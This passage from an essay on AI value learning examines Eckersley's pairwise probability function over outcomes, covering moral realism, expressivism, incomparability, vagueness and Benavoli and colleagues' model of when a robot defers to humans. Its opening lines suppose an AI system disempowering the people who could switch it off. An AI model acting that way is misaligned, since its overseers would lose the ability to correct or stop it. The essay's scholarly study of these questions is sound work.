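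The exception in the conjecture may also be very broad. People who can switch a system off, or who need the same land and electricity it does, probably threaten nearly every objective it might have. Eckersley's conjecture could then be true even if a system disempowered them.

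## What the approach assumes about value

Having an agent defer to people until it learns the correct ordering assumes that one exists. Eckersley discusses this assumption in two sentences. He writes that we can justify Z by holding that some total ordering of the states of the world is ultimately correct, but we don't know what it is. He adds that Z also fits the view that nobody could ever know it. The formalism also assumes that the correct ordering ranks every pair of outcomes, that one precise probability suits each pair, and that people's judgements are evidence about which outcome is better.

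### Whether a correct ordering exists

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion. For a realist, a credence of 0.7 that dialysis is better than hip replacements is like a credence of 0.7 that some large number is prime. In both cases the claim is either true or false, and the 0.7 measures how well the evidence supports it. If the correct ordering is unknowable, arguments can still raise or lower the credence, but nobody can find out whether a system's credences were calibrated.

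A realist may have some doubt about realism. Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.2 in error theory, the view that moral claims try to state facts but are never true. She gives 0.56 to dialysis being better and 0.24 to hip replacements being better. These add up to 0.8, but Eckersley's definition requires Z(A, B) and Z(B, A) to add up to 1. Dividing both by 0.8 gives 0.7 and 0.3, so Z(A, B) becomes the probability that A is better, given that a correct ordering exists. This probability seems a reasonable basis for decisions, because error theory gives no reason to choose either programme.

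People who think that value depends on human attitudes can interpret the probability differently. On one such view, A is better than B if people would prefer A after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. Z(A, B) is then a prediction about a process that nobody has carried out. *Value uncertainty*, a blog post about the ways people can be unsure of their own values, distinguishes between a person's present values, the values she would have with better information, the values she will have later, and her idealised values. In one example, Alan avoids refried beans because of how they look, but would change his mind if he tasted them. Similarly, a judge who has never visited a dialysis ward might change her mind about a comparison if she visited one.

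Idealisation might not lead to one definite ordering, because the result could depend on which arguments a person hears first. If she would favour dialysis after 70% of the possible sequences of arguments, then her values don't settle the question, and the 0.7 is a share of sequences, not a probability that dialysis is better. *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes replacing the term "moral uncertainty" with three clearer ideas: under-defined values like hers, uncertainty about one's idealised values, and uncertainty about whether moral realism is true.

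Someone may also have conflicting aims without being uncertain about either. *Value uncertainty* describes Dana, who values both maximising welfare and absolutely respecting people's rights. She would misunderstand her situation if she tried to work out which of these she "really" values. If she gave welfare a weight of 0.7 and rights a weight of 0.3, the weights would measure how important each aim feels to her, not how likely it is to be correct. Eckersley's supervisors, who are torn between aims they cannot trade off, may be more like Dana than like someone who is unsure which aim is correct.

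Another problem is that the idealised preferences of a whole population can form a cycle. Suppose that three equally large groups would, after full reflection, rank the hospital's programmes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If "better" means that an idealised majority would prefer it, then A is certainly better than B, B than C, and C than A. The circular sum is 3, above the limit of 2, so Z is incoherent even though we know everyone's idealised values. A correct total ordering would require a rule for combining people's rankings that never produces a cycle, and choosing that rule is itself a moral question.

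Moral uncertainty poses a more basic difficulty for expressivists. Expressivism is a form of non-cognitivism, the family of views on which moral judgements are desires or similar attitudes instead of beliefs. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book on moral uncertainty, argue that such uncertainty challenges the whole family. The philosopher Michael Smith set out the problem in 2002. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, lists the three ways in which Smith thinks evaluative judgements vary. Certitude is how confident the person is, robustness is how stable her confidence is as new information comes in, and importance is how much better she thinks one thing is than another.

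Judgements about value vary in certitude, importance and robustness, but desires vary only in strength and stability. Stability can represent robustness, but then strength has to represent both certitude and importance, and one can be high while the other is low. For example, a doctor can be 99% sure that more comfortable chairs would be an improvement, though a trivial one, and only 60% sure that a new treatment would be a huge improvement.

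In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) replies that some kinds of non-cognitivism have enough structure to represent both certitude and importance. He uses an attitude called "being for", which is directed at a response such as blame. To think that lying is wrong is to be for blaming people who lie. The strength of this attitude can represent certitude, and the amount of blame can represent importance. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* instead defends non-cognitivism by arguing that ambivalence can play the role of certitude. Bykvist and Jonas Olson have argued against Sepielli's account, so the question is still open.

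Z requires attitudes that come in degrees, and those degrees must obey the rules of probability. The triangle inequality, for instance, follows from logical relations between claims about which outcome is better. Expressivists must therefore explain how sentences that express attitudes can have logical relations. This is the Frege–Geach problem, and a solution must also cover sentences like "if dialysis is better, the hospital should fund it", in which the speaker expresses no attitude towards dialysis. Sepielli argues that any non-cognitivism with a chance of solving this problem, and some related ones about probabilistic consistency, can also answer Smith. If he is right, an expressivist who can explain ordinary moral reasoning can use Z too. Without such an explanation, a designer could still require coherence so that the system acts on a mixture of consistent rankings, but she couldn't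 say that an incoherent system was mistaken about anything.

### Whether the ordering ranks every pair

Even a realist may doubt that the correct ordering is total. Andersson and Herlitz, who edited a book on incommensurability, define it as the impossibility of determining how two options relate in the conventional terms "better", "worse" and "equally good". *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill and his co-authors, borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone who could become a clarinettist or a philosopher. Being an outstanding clarinettist is better than being a mediocre philosopher. But if she could be excellent at either, perhaps neither career is better and they aren't equally good.

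The small-improvement argument is the usual reason for denying that the careers are equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the clarinettist would make that career the better one, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. But the extra money doesn't seem to settle the choice. So the careers were not equal, and if neither was better, none of the three conventional relations holds between them. Raz defined two options as incommensurable when neither is better than the other, but a third option is, or could be, better than one of them and not better than the other.

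The premise most open to doubt is that neither career is better. Someone who can't say which is better may just not know, and she still wouldn't know if one of them paid slightly more. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, go further and argue that incomparability is impossible. On their view, the meaning of a comparative word such as "taller" or "better" guarantees that, of any two things it applies to, one is at least as tall, or at least as good, as the other. They argue that this principle explains why certain inferences seem obviously valid, and that denying it leads to absurd conclusions.

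Some arguments against incomparability rely on Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if x is good and y is not good, x is better than y. Suppose vaccination is incomparable with both a dialysis programme and a slightly improved version of it, and that the improved version is good while the original falls just short of good. If vaccination is good, it is better than the original programme. If vaccination is not good, the improved programme is better than vaccination. Either way, one of the supposedly incomparable pairs has a ranking. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) respond to these arguments and defend the possibility of incomparable value.

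Ruth Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, takes a third position, that things of value are never incomparable, because there are more ways to compare them than people usually suppose. She later named one of these ways parity. Her best-known argument for it begins with Mozart and a very bad painter, who are comparable because Mozart was the greater artist. A series of painters, each slightly better than the last, then leads from the bad painter to Michelangelo. If one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. But neither seems greater, and they aren't equal, because a slight improvement to one wouldn't make him greater than the other. They must therefore stand in a fourth relation, which is parity. This is a spectrum argument, so a critic can reply that somewhere in the series a small improvement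 does make a comparable pair incomparable.

The philosopher John Broome explains hard comparisons by vagueness. Eckersley cites Broome's vague neutral-level theory as a plausible example of an uncertain ordering that appears to satisfy the bounds. The neutral level is the welfare at which adding a person makes a world neither better nor worse. In a simple version of the theory, each person adds her welfare minus the neutral level to the value of the world. Suppose the level is vague between 0 and 4, so that any number in this range is an acceptable precise value for it.

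In the four worlds that illustrate Arrhenius's theorem, World 4 is better than World 3, and World 3 is exactly as good as World 2, wherever the level lies. But World 2 is better than World 1 only if the level is below about 1.01, and World 4 is better than World 1 only if it is below about 2.02. So Dominance Addition and Quality hold at some acceptable levels and fail at others. If we leave a pair unranked whenever its ranking differs between acceptable levels, exactly two of the four conditions are uncertain, which is the fewest possible for a partial ordering that violates none outright.

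We could also turn the theory into a table of probabilities by giving every level from 0 to 4 equal weight. The probability of violation is then about 0.51 for Quality and 0.75 for Dominance Addition. These add up to more than 1 because levels between 1.01 and 2.02 violate both conditions. On Broome's view no precise level is the true one, so each number is a weighted share of the acceptable ways of making "better" precise, not a credence about where the neutral level is, and we chose the equal weights.

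### A slight improvement as a test

An exact tie, ignorance and vagueness can all lead to Z(A, B) = 0.5, and a designer might enter the same number for an incomparable pair. Improving A slightly, say by one point, helps to separate these cases. If A and B were exactly equal before, the improved A is certainly better than B. If the designer's uncertainty about their difference follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, Z rises only to 0.54. If she finds two theories equally likely, and one puts A 50 points above B while the other puts it 50 points below, Z stays at 0.5. If A and B are incomparable or on a par, the improved A is still not better than B.

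| Why Z(A, B) is 0.5 | After a slight improvement to A | Original pair, with all the facts and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are exactly equal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nobody knows which is better | slightly above 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Two opposed theories are equally credible | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| "Better" is vague | 0.5 or slightly above | still between 0 and 1 |
| A and B are incomparable or on a par | neither is better | neither is better |

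Improving one option can show whether two options are tied, but it doesn't separate vagueness from ignorance, or incomparability from an even split between theories. The two states in each of these pairs respond differently to evidence. Knowing everything relevant would remove ignorance but leave vagueness and incomparability. No designer can know that much, so a probability of 0.5 that survives years of argument is only weak evidence that the two options have no ranking. Coherence doesn't help either, because it allows any probability from 0.5 to 1 after the improvement.

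Forced choices make the test harder to interpret. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models someone who has a separate utility function for each of two aims. When she has to choose between incomparable options, she combines the two functions with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose that dialysis is 10 points better than vaccination for saving lives and 10 points worse for relieving pain. Her weight on saving lives averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so she chooses dialysis half the time. If an improvement raises its advantage in saving lives to 11 points, she chooses it about 68% of the time. Her choices look like those of someone who was unsure which option was better and was partly persuaded by the improvement, although she finds the options incomparable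 both before and after it. A designer who let her answer "neither is better" both times could tell the two cases apart.

### One number for each pair

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A credence of 0.5 can come from a thorough study of both programmes or from knowing nothing about either. One remedy is to use a set of probabilities, which might run from 0 to 1 with no evidence and would shrink as evidence came in. The system could then tell a well-supported 0.5 from one based on no evidence, but it would need a rule for acting when probabilities in the set favour different options.

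*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains that a range of numbers can also represent the lack of a precise fact. Chile's latitude, for example, is best given as a range, 17 to 56 degrees south, and we aren't uncertain which point in the range is the right one. The paper proposes that a moral theory can likewise assign an option a range of values. Such a theory can leave some pairs of options unranked and still imply that bombing a school is far worse than donating $4,999 to a malaria charity instead of $5,000. The drawback is permissiveness, because if a theory only ranks options, without indicating how much better one is than another, the usable decision rules will generally forbid only options that another option dominates.

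*Moral Uncertainty* suggests a rule that fills in the missing comparisons in every possible way and counts one option as more appropriate than another only if it has the higher expected value in every case. This rule can solve a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In a hospital version, an official tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes contains the dialysis grant and which the vaccination grant, then adds a small bonus to the left one. If the grants are incomparable even when one has the bonus, the contents of the left envelope aren't better than those of the right, whichever way the coin fell. But each envelope is equally likely to hold either grant, and only the left one has the bonus, so it seems irrational to take the right one. The rule favours the left envelope because it has the higher expected value however the comparisons are filled in. A system that used only the pairwise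 probabilities for the contents would give the left envelope about a 0.5 chance of being better, and would have no basis for choosing it.

The rule has trouble with radical incomparability, the view that some kinds of value can never be traded off against each other. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.99 in a theory on which dialysis is 10 points better than vaccination, and 0.01 in a theory on which they are radically incomparable. One way of filling in the second theory puts vaccination 10,000 points ahead, so the expected difference is 9.9 − 100 = −90.1. Other ways favour dialysis, so the rule gives no answer. *Moral Uncertainty* calls this problem infectious incomparability. Pairwise probabilities limit the problem, because the probability that dialysis is better stays between 0.99 and 1 however we fill in the second theory's ranking. It stays in that range because Z ignores the size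 of the difference, which also explains the missed bonus.

Benavoli and colleagues make a safety argument for letting preferences be incomplete. They study a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it must learn from her choices. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to her. Deferring is always optimal if she never makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain what she wants, but never optimal if she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty. For example, a robot certain that dialysis is worth 10 and that doing nothing is worth 5 gets 10 by acting, but only 9.5 by deferring to someone who chooses wrongly 10% of the time. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility function never deferred.

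A rational person who is forced to choose between incomparable options sometimes reverses herself, so she looks as if she makes mistakes. A robot without uncertainty would then never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people must be able to report incomparability, so that the robot can learn several utility functions for each person. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, which means that no alternative is better according to the person's combined aims. This guarantee is weaker than optimality. When those aims conflict, acting without asking may not be dominated either, so the theorem doesn't require the robot to defer, although Benavoli and colleagues expect the extra uncertainty to make it defer more often.

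Benavoli and colleagues reply to critics who want AI systems to learn with sets of probabilities that how a system learns is a separate issue from what it learns about. A system can use ordinary precise probabilities to learn that someone's preferences are incomplete. Eckersley's function could do this with a third entry for each pair. The three entries might be 0.5 that dialysis is better, 0.2 that vaccination is better, and 0.3 that neither is. If we then had to rank the pair, the probability of dialysis coming first could be anything from 0.5 to 0.8.

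A third entry would change the test for coherence. Suppose that improved dialysis is certainly better than the original and that vaccination is certainly incomparable with both. The probability that improved dialysis is better than the original is 1, but the probabilities that improved dialysis is better than vaccination and that vaccination is better than the original are both 0. The triangle inequality fails, because it would require 1 ≤ 0 + 0. The lower limit for chains still holds, because partial orderings are transitive. The 1/n limit also holds if an unranked step counts as half a violation, because a partial ordering that violates no step of the circle leaves at least two steps unranked, which together count as at least one violation.

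The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from incomplete comparisons but ends with a utility function. Each of his partial preferences is a single mental model, such as "the more people smile, the better", that ranks some worlds and leaves out the others. One version of his method gives the worlds in each ranking evenly spaced scores centred on zero, then takes a weighted sum of the scores from different partial preferences. Four lengths of waiting time would score −3, −1, 1 and 3, and three degrees of pain relief would score −2, 0 and 2, so with equal weights the shortest wait counts for more than the best pain relief. Splitting the worst degree of pain relief into three almost identical ones changes the pain relief scores to −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the best pain relief then counts for more than the shortest wait. Better weights could correct this, but the method would need a way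 to choose them, and the result would still be a total ordering.

### Human judgements as evidence

The usual way to train Z assumes that people's choices are evidence of which outcomes are better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong foundation, because people construct them from reasons and values. One judge may prefer dialysis because it saves lives, and another because her brother needs it. A record of their choices doesn't show these reasons, though they may lead the judges to disagree about the next pair. The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health and fairness, then weighs the standards against each other where she can, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. A function trained only on her final choices must infer the first two stages.

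The paper also argues against storing comparisons between whole histories of the world, or a distribution over such comparisons, because the list would be enormous and would give almost no guidance in new situations. A neural network doesn't need to store the list because it computes Z(a, b) from descriptions. But its outputs for new pairs depend on which features of the descriptions it has learned to use, and those features may have little to do with the judges' reasons.

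Even simple choices are evidence of what people value only if we assume something about the mistakes people make. *Value uncertainty* asks whether Garry Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue shows that he valued losing. We know it doesn't, because we know he was trying to win. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favoring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out absurd ones, such as the hypothesis that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. The paper recommends assuming that people use limited time and attention sensibly, so that decisions made after longer thought count for more.

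A defender of Z can accept much of this criticism. Human choices are only part of the evidence behind Z, not its subject, and a constructed judgement can still be good evidence. Jurors construct a verdict while they deliberate, but the verdict is still evidence about guilt if they are more likely to convict the guilty than the innocent. Likewise, judges' votes for dialysis are evidence that it is better if they are more likely to vote for it when it is. This reply assumes that a correct ordering exists, because without one the votes could be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

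Some critics deny that human values have any such ground truth, partly because the right value to act on changes with small details. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but perhaps not if it is your sister's. Z can allow for this if the outcomes include the details, so that leaving your sister's party and leaving a stranger's are different outcomes, but we then learn less about other pairs from each judgement. The philosophers Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms suggest a different target for some decisions. When two people decide who gets the last biscuit, they may have no objective way to compare how much each wants it, but they can settle on a convention. A system could learn to predict such conventions, although two people can also settle on one that harms everybody else.

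Human judgements also come only from living people. Eckersley notes that pooling the preferences of existing people may already commit a system to the view that they count for more than people who might exist later. He warns that this could lead to what economists call a dictatorship of the present. The bias matters most for the comparisons that motivated his proposal, because three of the four worlds in Arrhenius's circle contain 99 million people who don't exist in World 1. Asking more judges wouldn't correct it, because none of them could belong to the missing population.

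*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes replacing preferences with standards for each system's social role, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake in the system. An AI system in a hospital would then follow an agreed policy for allocating care instead of estimating which outcome is better overall, and staff could check some of its judgements against that policy. But an agreed standard can also rank every outcome against every other. Quality-adjusted life-years are an official standard that does this, and Eckersley points out that the impossibility theorems apply to them too. A policy that left the hardest pairs unranked would avoid violating any of the theorems' principles outright, but someone would still have to decide those cases.
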